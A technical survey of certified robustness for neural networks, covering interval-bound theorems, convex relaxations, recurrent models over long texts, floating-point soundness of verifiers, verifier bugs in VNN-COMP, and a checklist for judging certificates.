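Certified training loses clean accuracy. Better training could never recover it if no accurate network had tight interval bounds, but if such networks exist, the loss comes from their size or from how people train them.

### Accurate networks with tight bounds exist

The bounds depend on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself. Take the function that is 1 for x ≤ 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. Two ReLU networks that compute it are

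1 − max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1) and max(0, 1 − max(0, x)).

For x in [0, 2], IBP gives [−1, 2] for the first network and the exact range, [0, 1], for the second, whose outer ReLU cuts off the impossible negative values.

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) uses the same function as an example and proves that every continuous function can be approximated by a network with nearly exact interval bounds. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs and any error δ > 0, there is a single ReLU network for which, on every box in the set, the IBP lower and upper bounds are within δ of the minimum and maximum of f on that box. A single point is also a box, so the network's ordinary outputs are within δ of f too.

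Suppose that a complete verifier has proved an accurate network robust on some test images. Each proof gives a positive lowest margin, and since there are finitely many images, we can choose δ below the smallest of these margins. Applying the theorem to the margins gives another network that classifies the same images correctly and that IBP alone can prove robust on all of them. As Baader and colleagues put it, if we fail to find this network, either our network was too small or the optimiser failed. Interval arithmetic by itself therefore does not force the loss of accuracy, provided the network can be as large as necessary.

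### How large the construction becomes

The proof cuts the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. Each slice has its own subnetwork, which outputs 0 where f lies well below the slice and δ/2 where f lies well above it. ReLUs clip this output so that its interval bounds stay within [0, δ/2]. The sum of these outputs, plus the minimum of f, approximates f.

On a box where f ranges over [l, u], the slices well below l and well above u have exact bounds. The slices well inside [l, u] vary over their full height, so [0, δ/2] is correct for them as well. Only slices near l and u can have imprecise bounds, at most two at each end, which limits the error to δ.

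To build a slice, the proof uses a grid over the inputs, fine enough that f changes by at most δ/2 between neighbouring grid points. For each block of the grid on which f lies above the slice, the subnetwork contains a "bump", a function that is 1 on the block and drops to 0 before the next grid points. The subnetwork adds the bumps and clips the sum at 1. If a box lies inside one of these blocks, that block's bump is exactly 1, and clipping removes whatever the other bumps add.

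For 3x − x³ on [−2, 2], with δ = 1.6 and five slices, the resulting network has interval bounds of [−2, 1.2] on the box [−1, 1]. The function's true range there is [−2, 2], so the upper bound is off by 0.8. (It may lie below the true maximum of f because it only has to enclose the network's outputs.)

The construction needs too many bumps to be practical. Suppose f changes no faster than its inputs, which lie between 0 and 1, and δ is 0.1. The grid then needs 20 steps along each axis, which gives 20 cells for one input, 400 for two, and about 10¹⁰²⁰ for the 784 pixels of a small greyscale image. The construction may need a bump for every cell, and more for the larger blocks.

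### Other activations, and the difficulty of finding the network

In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) extended the theorem to almost every common activation function. Their proof only requires that the activation can be used to build a function that never decreases and levels off on both sides. The sigmoid is already such a function. With ReLUs, max(0, 1 − max(0, −x)) rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and is flat elsewhere. Multiplying the input by a large number makes the rise almost a vertical step, and steps combine into bumps. For m inputs, a bump built this way uses 4m + 2 ReLUs, compared with 10m − 3 in the original construction, but the number of bumps still grows exponentially with m.

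They also proved that no fast method can produce such networks in general, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. If a fast method could turn any network into an equivalent one with bounds within δ, running IBP once on the new network would give the original network's range to within δ. Wang and colleagues show that finding the range this closely is NP-hard for every δ below 1/2 when the network's outputs lie between 0 and 1. For δ of 1/2 or more, the problem is trivial because [1/2, 1/2] is always close enough. The proof encodes a logical puzzle in a network whose maximum is above 1/2 + δ if the puzzle has a solution and at most 1/2 − δ if it has none.

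This is a worst-case statement. It doesn't show that training on photographs has to fail, and it leaves open whether small networks with tight bounds exist but are hard to find.

### Three points that defeat interval analysis

Two years after the first theorem, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved a negative result in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. They consider three points on a line, −2, 0 and 2, labelled minus, plus and minus, and networks that classify each point by the sign of a single output. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so the intervals around them do not overlap at any radius below 1. However, no single feed-forward ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, has interval bounds with the correct sign around all three points at every radius below 1.

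A network can easily be robust at all these radii. One example is 1 − |x|, written as

1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x).

On [−r, r], both hidden units lie in [0, r], so IBP gives [1 − 2r, 1] and proves the middle point only for radii below 1/2. A deeper network does better. Let

s(x) = max(0, 1 − max(0, 5.5 − 5x)),

which is 0 up to x = 0.9 and 1 from x = 1.1 onwards, and let the output be 1 − 2s(x) − 2s(−x). IBP now proves the middle point for every radius below 0.95 and the outer points for every radius below 1. Steeper steps bring 0.95 closer to 1, but never all the way.

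A network that meets the requirement is positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity its output is 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that whenever a ReLU network has the same output at several inputs, some box strictly inside the smallest box around those inputs has interval output bounds that contain this output. There is therefore an interval [a, b] strictly between −1 and 1 for which the output bounds contain 0. This interval lies within some radius r < 1 of the middle point, so IBP cannot prove the sign at that radius.

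The two theorems are compatible because the positive one allows an error δ. At a fixed radius r, the function 1 − |x| stays at least 1 − r away from zero around each of the three points, so a network with an error below 1 − r is enough, and the positive theorem guarantees that one exists. As r approaches 1, the permitted error shrinks to zero, and each r may need a different network. The negative theorem rules out a single network that works for every r.

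Mirman and colleagues say their three-point theorem explains the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. But certified training uses a fixed radius, at which the theorem rules nothing out unless the boxes around differently labelled images touch.

Their second theorem applies at smaller radii, but only to networks with one hidden layer. It concerns points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, where the network must output exactly 1 and −1 at the points. For any radius α up to 1, IBP cannot certify such a network at ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, so nine points are too many when α = 0.5. One hidden layer is still enough to make a network robust. A second hidden layer removes the limit for every α below 1, because the network can put one steep step like s between each pair of neighbouring points. Every step is then constant on every box, so the interval bounds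 are exact.

The results depend on activation functions that never decrease. If the absolute value were an activation, IBP would bound 1 − |x| exactly. But in preliminary experiments, Mirman and colleagues found that such activations did not make networks easier to train or certify.

### What tighter relaxations can express

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* which functions have a network whose bounds are exact (δ = 0) on every box. The table gives the answers for continuous functions of one input that consist of finitely many straight pieces. The triangle relaxation keeps the upper line of a ReLU and both lower lines (0 and z), making it the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU. Multi-neuron relaxations treat several ReLUs of a layer together.

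| Bounds | Functions that only rise or only fall | Convex functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Yes | Not all | No |
| DeepPoly with one fixed lower slope | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Triangle relaxation | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Multi-neuron relaxation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With two inputs, no relaxation that treats ReLUs one at a time can give exact bounds on every box, even for a function as simple as max(x, y). The natural network for it is y + max(0, x − y). On the box [0, 1] × [0, 1], the ReLU's upper line is (x − y + 1)/2, so the upper bound on the output is (x + y + 1)/2. This reaches 3/2 at x = y = 1, while the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that every other ReLU network for this function also gives inexact bounds on some box. The exact range is easy to find by other means. The function never decreases as either input increases, so it is enough to evaluate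 it at the box's lowest and highest corners.

Treating the ReLU together with both inputs gives exact bounds for this network. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, show that deeper networks defeat this approach too, even if the relaxation treats all the units of a layer together. In their example, x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1] and the first layer computes

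h₁ = max(0, −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The pair (h₁, h₂) can be (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never their midpoint, (1, 1), which any convex set containing both points must include. If later layers compute |h₁ − 1| + |h₂ − 1|, the true minimum is 1, but the relaxation must allow 0. Multiplying the output by a constant can make this error arbitrarily large. The theorem also covers relaxations that span several layers at once, up to any fixed fraction of the network less than the whole. Its proof has been checked in the proof assistant Lean. Exact verification of general networks therefore needs something beyond a convex relaxation, such as splitting into cases.

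Mao and colleagues also prove that every continuous piecewise linear function has some network that a multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly on a given input region. They contrast this with the impossibility result for max(x, y), but that result demands exact bounds on every box. On one given box, even plain intervals can be exact. The network

1 − max(0, 1 − y − max(0, x − y))

equals max(x, y) on [0, 1] × [0, 1], and IBP gives it exactly the range [0, 1], because the extra ReLU cuts off everything above 1. The trick is of little use for verification, since one has to know the true range to decide where to cut.

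### Networks computed in floating point

All these theorems assume exact real numbers, and their constructions may use weights too large for a machine to store. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies networks as machines compute them, with every sum and product rounded to the nearest floating-point number. The target can be any function, continuous or not, with its values rounded to floating-point numbers. The paper proves that some network's interval bounds equal the rounded target's smallest and largest values, with no error δ, on every box of floating-point numbers between −1 and 1.

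The stronger result is possible because a machine can represent only finitely many numbers. The three-point argument relied on a continuous output that passes through 0 at −1 and 1. A floating-point classifier can jump from positive to negative between two neighbouring machine numbers, so it never has to output 0.

The theorem holds even for the identity activation, which returns its input unchanged, because rounding supplies the nonlinearity that a network normally gets from its activation functions. Hwang and colleagues conclude that additions and multiplications alone can reproduce any floating-point program that halts, if its inputs are finite.

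The intervals in this theorem enclose the rounded outputs for a fixed order of additions. A machine that adds in another order computes a different function, and the bounds may not cover its outputs. Like the earlier theorems, this one proves that a network exists but doesn't give a practical way to train it.

### Bounds on sequences of growing length

A recurrent network processes a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and keeps a state of fixed size. In many recent designs, each step replaces the state h with Th + u, where T controls how much of the old state remains and u adds the new token's contribution. If every token may change a little, the interval bounds have to remain useful over thousands of steps. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* finds that whether they do depends on the form of T.

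In Mamba, minGRU and the real-valued form of S4D, each number in the state has its own factor between 0 and 1. Once IBP has computed intervals for these factors and for u, repeating the step adds no further excess. For example, if the factor is 0.9 and u lies in [−ε, ε], both the radius IBP computes for the state and the true radius approach 10ε.

Other versions of S4D use complex numbers, which rotate the state as they shrink it. This causes the wrapping effect. The study's example is

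h₁′ = 0.6(h₁ + h₂) + 0.5x and h₂′ = 0.6(h₂ − h₁) + 0.5x,

with x in [−ε, ε]. Apart from the new input, each step shrinks the state's length by a factor of about 0.85, so the state never gets further than 4.7ε from zero. But the radius of the interval bounds after t steps is 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1), which is about 200 million ε after 100 steps. Enclosing the state in a disk instead of a box gives the correct limit of 4.7ε, because a rotated disk is still a disk.

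In the older LSTM and GRU designs, the factors depend on the previous state. Because the state stays within [−1, 1], the bounds remain finite, but they can become useless. The study constructs an LSTM in which the effect of small disturbances fades, but whose interval bounds approach a width of at least 0.94 however small ε is.

The experiments used small two-layer models that classify film reviews of up to 512 tokens, preceded by neutral text. The first measurement was the ratio of the margin lost in the interval bounds to the loss predicted from the network's actual sensitivity. For the ten models with factors between 0 and 1, this ratio hardly changed when the neutral text grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens. It ranged from about 500 to 178,000, and only certified training brought it down to about 2. For two complex-valued models, the ratio was about 10⁶⁵ with no added text, and with 1,024 extra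 tokens the bounds on almost every review exceeded the largest number the machine can store. With disks instead of intervals, the same two models had ratios of 5,200 to 6,200 at every length.

For the LSTM and GRU models, the study changed one token at a time and measured the largest provable radius. With IBP, the radius for a token 16 steps before the end was about a ten-thousandth of the radius for the last token, and IBP proved nothing for tokens 128 or more steps back. CROWN proved at least a tenth of the last-token radius at 64 steps, but each bound took almost three minutes to compute.

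For the first group of models, one calculation can also cover a review preceded by any number of copies of a passage, even if each copy is changed differently. As the passage repeats, the intervals settle to a fixed width, and a slightly larger box contains the model's state after any number of copies. For models trained without regard to these bounds, the method certified at most 0.5% of reviews, even when each input value could change by only 10⁻⁸.

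Training on short texts can hide the problem. Suppose a unit computes ah + (1 − a)u with a = 0.9999 and u in [−ε, ε]. After 512 tokens its radius is only 0.05ε, but over an unlimited text it grows to ε. A network can therefore lower its training loss by making units forget slowly, without becoming more robust on long texts. To prevent this, the study added the bound for any number of copies to the training loss and limited how slowly units may forget. With both changes, minGRU-type models reached 83.7% clean accuracy, and 72.2% of reviews had a certificate against synonym substitutions for every number of copies. Two of three Mamba models trained the same way fell below 78% clean accuracy.

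These certificates cover repetitions of one given passage. When the preceding text could be any sequence of a single repeated neutral token, the method certified 85.5% of reviews for Mamba and 75.7% for the minGRU-type models, but with a choice of eight tokens it certified none. The limit on slow units also shortens the models' memory. After a review was followed by 4,096 words of neutral text, the models held no detectable trace of the review.

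## How a certified network can still fail

A robustness certificate is a proof about what the network's formula outputs in exact arithmetic. The network can still fail in use because the computer running it rounds numbers, because a bug in the verifier made the proof wrong, or because the proved claim doesn't cover the actual danger.

### When the machine adds in another order

The result of floating-point addition can depend on the order of the terms. Suppose a machine keeps two significant digits and has to add 100 and five 4s. If it starts with 100, each step gives 104, which it rounds back to 100, so the result is 100. If it adds the 4s first, it gets 20 and then the correct sum, 120.

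A unit in a neural network may add thousands of terms, in an order that depends on the hardware and the software library. The deployed network may therefore compute something slightly different from what the verifier analysed. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 the organisers of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, found that some counterexamples violated a claim on one machine but not on another.

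Outward rounding alone does not guarantee that the interval contains the machine's result. Adding the 4s first in interval arithmetic gives [120, 120], which contains the exact sum, but a machine that starts with 100 returns a number outside that interval. The interval is certain to contain the machine's result if the verifier uses the same number format as the machine and performs the same operations in the same order. Each result rounded to nearest then stays inside its interval, because the lower bound is rounded down and the upper bound is rounded up.

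Covering every order takes an extra allowance. If each addition has a relative error of at most u, then adding n numbers in any order gives a result that differs from the exact sum by at most

((1 + u)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) × (the sum of the absolute values),

provided that no number becomes too large for the format. In the two-digit example, u is 5% and n is 6, so the allowance is about 33 and the interval becomes roughly [87, 153], which contains 100.

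A smaller allowance can fail. The verifier GPUPoly, described in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), widens each term of a sum to the machine numbers on either side of it, to cover other orders of addition. In the example, 100 becomes [99, 110] and each 4 becomes [3.9, 4.1]. Adding the small terms first then gives [110, 140], which still leaves out 100.

Rounding can also invalidate the rules for bounding activation functions. Softsign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases in exact arithmetic, so its values at an interval's endpoints give its range over that interval. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that the 32-bit version decreases in places. Bounds taken only from the endpoints could therefore miss a value that the machine returns.

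In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds enclose the network's exact output, and practically sound if they enclose whatever the deployed network returns. To test practical soundness, Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on features of the deployment environment, such as the order of additions or the number format. These networks could mislead every verifier they tested. Jia and Rinard had already shown in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that rounding can invalidate the guarantees of two verifiers.

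### How much rounding matters in practice

These demonstrations used specially constructed networks or inputs, so they do not show how often ordinary certificates fail. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, investigated this for certificates that rely on a *Lipschitz constant* instead of passing boxes through the network. The constant is a number L such that moving the input by a distance d changes the margin between two logits by at most L × d. If the margin at an input is greater than L × ε for every rival class, no input within distance ε changes the prediction. Distance here is straight-line distance, so the allowed inputs form a ball instead of a box.

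*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) presents a certifier and proves it correct. Murray later tested this certifier. It calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors, but it assumes that the network makes none either.

Murray tested three image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic and found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search through ordinary 8-bit images found none at the usual radii, such as 0.3 for MNIST digits. The certificates' margins there were large enough to cover the rounding error, although the certifier had not checked this.

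When an adversary could choose the weights, however, some certificates were false. An altered MNIST classifier was 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% for the original, and the certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the certified radius that the network classified differently. The same test refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) for pictures of clothing and 370 (7.9%) for CIFAR-10 photographs. The search can miss false certificates, so the true numbers may be higher.

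Rounding therefore seems a minor risk at ordinary radii when the owner trained the network, but it becomes a serious risk when the network comes from someone with a reason to deceive, because the accuracy and the certificates may both look normal.

### What it costs to cover rounding

The most direct remedy is to account for rounding throughout the verifier. GPUPoly does this by replacing each coefficient of its linear bounds with an interval. This doubles its memory use and more than doubles the number of operations. GPUPoly also cannot use standard matrix routines, because they do not round in the required directions.

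Murray's remedy is to keep the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and bound the rounding separately. The check becomes

margin > L × ε + E₁ + E₂,

where E₁ bounds the effect of rounding on the margin at the given input, and E₂ bounds it at every other input in the ball. Both are needed because the proof starts from a margin that the machine computed, uses the Lipschitz constant to bound the exact margin elsewhere, and then has to return to what the machine would compute there. If the margin is 0.50 and L × ε is 0.36, for example, the certificate holds as long as E₁ + E₂ is below 0.14. The bounds cover any order of additions.

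Worst-case values of E₁ and E₂ can be much too large. To reduce both terms, the owner can also run the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and measure how far the 32-bit values differ from the 64-bit values at the given input. The table compares the certified accuracy using these measurements with GPUPoly's. EMNIST is a dataset of handwritten characters.

| Images | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, 32-bit | GPUPoly, exact arithmetic | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
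|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4% | 95.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.5% | 79.1% | 49.4% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 41.3% | 0.02% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.4% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.3% | 70.1% | 54.5% | 0% |

GPUPoly certifies a box that fits inside Murray's ball, which is a weaker claim, so it is fairest to compare each tool's two columns with each other. GPUPoly loses so much because it adds an allowance to every product, and these allowances grow from layer to layer. Even when Murray modified GPUPoly to undercount 32-bit rounding, its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 3.0%.

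Without the measurements, Murray's figure for CIFAR-10 falls to 17.0%. CIFAR-10 inputs are large compared with the radius, and rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. Network size is not the main reason for the drop, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same design and loses less than one percentage point.

Each check took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop, after a one-off calculation of L that took seconds to a few minutes. A proof assistant checked the theory, but the result also depends on the program, which is unverified Python. The theory doesn't cover processors that merge several operations into one, or activation functions that introduce rounding, such as the sigmoid.

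After allowing for rounding error, both tools kept all their certificates in 64-bit arithmetic but certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 inputs. For a sum of that many products, the allowance for rounding is about 0.02% of the sum of the products' absolute values in 32-bit arithmetic, but about 350% in 16-bit arithmetic.

Other methods are more precise but handle smaller networks. FMIPVerify uses a form of mixed-integer programming that accounts for rounding, but according to Murray it was tested on images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of those in the table. Another option is to translate the network into ordinary program code and give it to a general software verifier, which analyses the actual floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tests this approach on networks with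 up to 170,000 parameters, and Murray notes that the verifiers solved few of the problems.

### Bugs in the verifier

A correct method can still give false proofs if the code that implements it has errors. Tobler and colleagues found three faults in an earlier Lipschitz certifier by Klas Leino and colleagues. One fault could make the computed Lipschitz constants far too small. On a network that triggered it, the certifier reported that 98.42% of the MNIST test images were correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. An attack then changed the network's answer for 8,682 of the certified images.

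Another fault made the program certify any output whose logits were all equal, at any radius, even though the smallest change could break the tie. The third fault came from rounding, which could turn a very small Lipschitz constant into zero.

The method also had a weakness that debugging could not fix. It estimated how much each weight matrix can stretch its input, using a procedure that approaches the true value from below. If the procedure stops early, its estimate is too low and the certificate may be false. Tobler and colleagues used a procedure that approaches the true value from above, so stopping early only makes the certificate more conservative.

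They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check that code meets its specification. The proof covers the code that computes the Lipschitz bounds and the code that checks each output against them. Formally verifying a program typically takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. Computing with exact fractions is also slow. Bounding the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network took tens of hours. Murray's later version handled the whole network in 19.5 seconds by using 64-bit arithmetic and tracking its errors.

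Most verifiers have no such proof, so users have to rely on testing. The table shows how many wrong answers the VNN-COMP organisers recorded in the regular track. In 2025 they scored the results twice, first requiring counterexamples to violate the claim exactly and then allowing a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

| Tool | 2025, exact | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
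| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, and missing or invalid counterexamples make up all of Agate's total. The tolerance slightly enlarges the set of inputs and outputs that count as violations, so one tool can prove the original claim while another finds a counterexample to the relaxed claim. In 2025, this caused 382 of SobolBox's proofs to be counted as wrong instead of right.

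Ladner and colleagues describe the rule that replaced it in 2026. A counterexample's input must lie exactly within the allowed set, and the organisers run it through the network with fixed software versions. If the output violates the claim only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample does not count against another tool's proof.

Comparing tools exposes a false proof only if one of them finds a counterexample. In a 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set of vision transformers, and no other tool could refute any of them. The organisers later traced the result to a problem with an external solver that Marabou used.

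Benchmarks with known answers avoid this difficulty. The competition has 100 networks that encode logical puzzles, and the organisers know in advance which half of the puzzles can be solved. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) contains 26 networks with a total of 206 planted counterexamples that the usual attacks do not find. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these cases must be wrong. The test revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. It also includes cases without planted counterexamples, so that developers can't assume every claim is false.

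A verifier can pass such tests and still have other bugs. It is safer if the verifier also outputs a proof that a small, separate program can check, because users then need to trust only the checker. Some verifiers already do this, and the organisers of VNN-COMP hope to require it eventually.

### When the claim misses the danger

Even a true certificate, checked on the machine that runs the network, may offer little security. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the field overstates its results by presenting them as guarantees against attack. A certificate shows only that the prediction stays the same near an input, not that the prediction is correct or that the input is genuine.

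The two-input network from the first section correctly assigns (0.6, 0.2) to class A. If an attacker changes both values by 0.25, to (0.35, 0.45), the network assigns the input to B. Within a radius of 0.09 around this new point, the logit of A is at most 0.08 and the logit of B is 0.1, so the wrong answer has a valid certificate.

A network's wrong answers can be certified as robust even when there is no attack. On a physics data set in Murray's study, the largest network classified 71.9% of the test cases correctly. In exact arithmetic, the certifier proved predictions robust for 82.9% of the cases, but only 62.7% were both certified and correct, so the network gave a certified wrong answer in about a fifth of all cases.

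Attackers can also make changes that the certificate does not cover. A certificate for a box of radius 0.1 does not cover changing one pixel by 0.2. A certificate for a ball of radius 0.3 around a 784-pixel image covers an equal change to every pixel only up to 0.3/√784, or about 0.011 per pixel. Rotating or shifting an image slightly can change many pixels by large amounts. These certificates also do not address tampering with the training data or theft of the model.

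Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates can reduce security. An attacker can use published certificates to rule out places to search, so Cullen and colleagues recommend showing them only to people trusted with access to the model. They also warn that the result may be "security theater" if a deployer who believes the model is secure neglects other defences.

The guarantee is still worth having, even if other attacks remain possible, because it stops every attack that stays within the certified radius. If a received input has a certificate for radius r, and the attacker changed the original by at most r, then the original lies within r of the received input and the network gives both the same class. The user can know this without seeing the original. In the example, the certificate had a radius of only 0.09 and the attacker had made a change of 0.25, so the guarantee did not apply.

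Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction is safe from attackers who stay within the radius and that partial protection has value. They object that real attackers don't have to stay within that radius, and that words such as "certified" and "guaranteed" lead people to forget this. The defence of certification is convincing where something outside the network enforces the limit, such as a sensor with a known maximum error. It is weaker for images uploaded by strangers, who can alter them however they like.

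### Checking a certificate

Someone who receives a certificate can ask the following questions before relying on it:

1. Is the verified network the one in use? Converting the weights to 16 bits or merging layers after verification changes the calculation.
2. Do the bounds cover the machine's output or only the exact one? If only the exact one, ask for the smallest proved margin. For a network from a trusted source, a margin of 0.5 usually leaves ample room for 32-bit rounding, but a margin of 10⁻⁷ does not.
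3. Who chose the weights? If the supplier is not trustworthy, insist on a certificate that covers rounding in the network as well as in the verifier.
4. Which version of which verifier produced the proof, and how did it perform on problems with known answers? For an important claim, repeat the proof with a verifier that uses a different method and shares little code.
5. Is the guarantee certain or only probable? NNV, for example, has a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.
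6. Which changes does the claim allow, and in what units? Many networks rescale their inputs first, so a radius of 0.1 may not mean a tenth of the brightness range.
7. Does the reported percentage count only correct predictions, and does it treat undecided cases as unproved?
8. Does the certificate cover test examples or the inputs that arrive in use? A high score on a test set does not certify any new input.
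9. What happens to an input without a certificate? The system could send it to a person or a second check, but if it treats every input alike, certifying inputs as they arrive does not change any decision.
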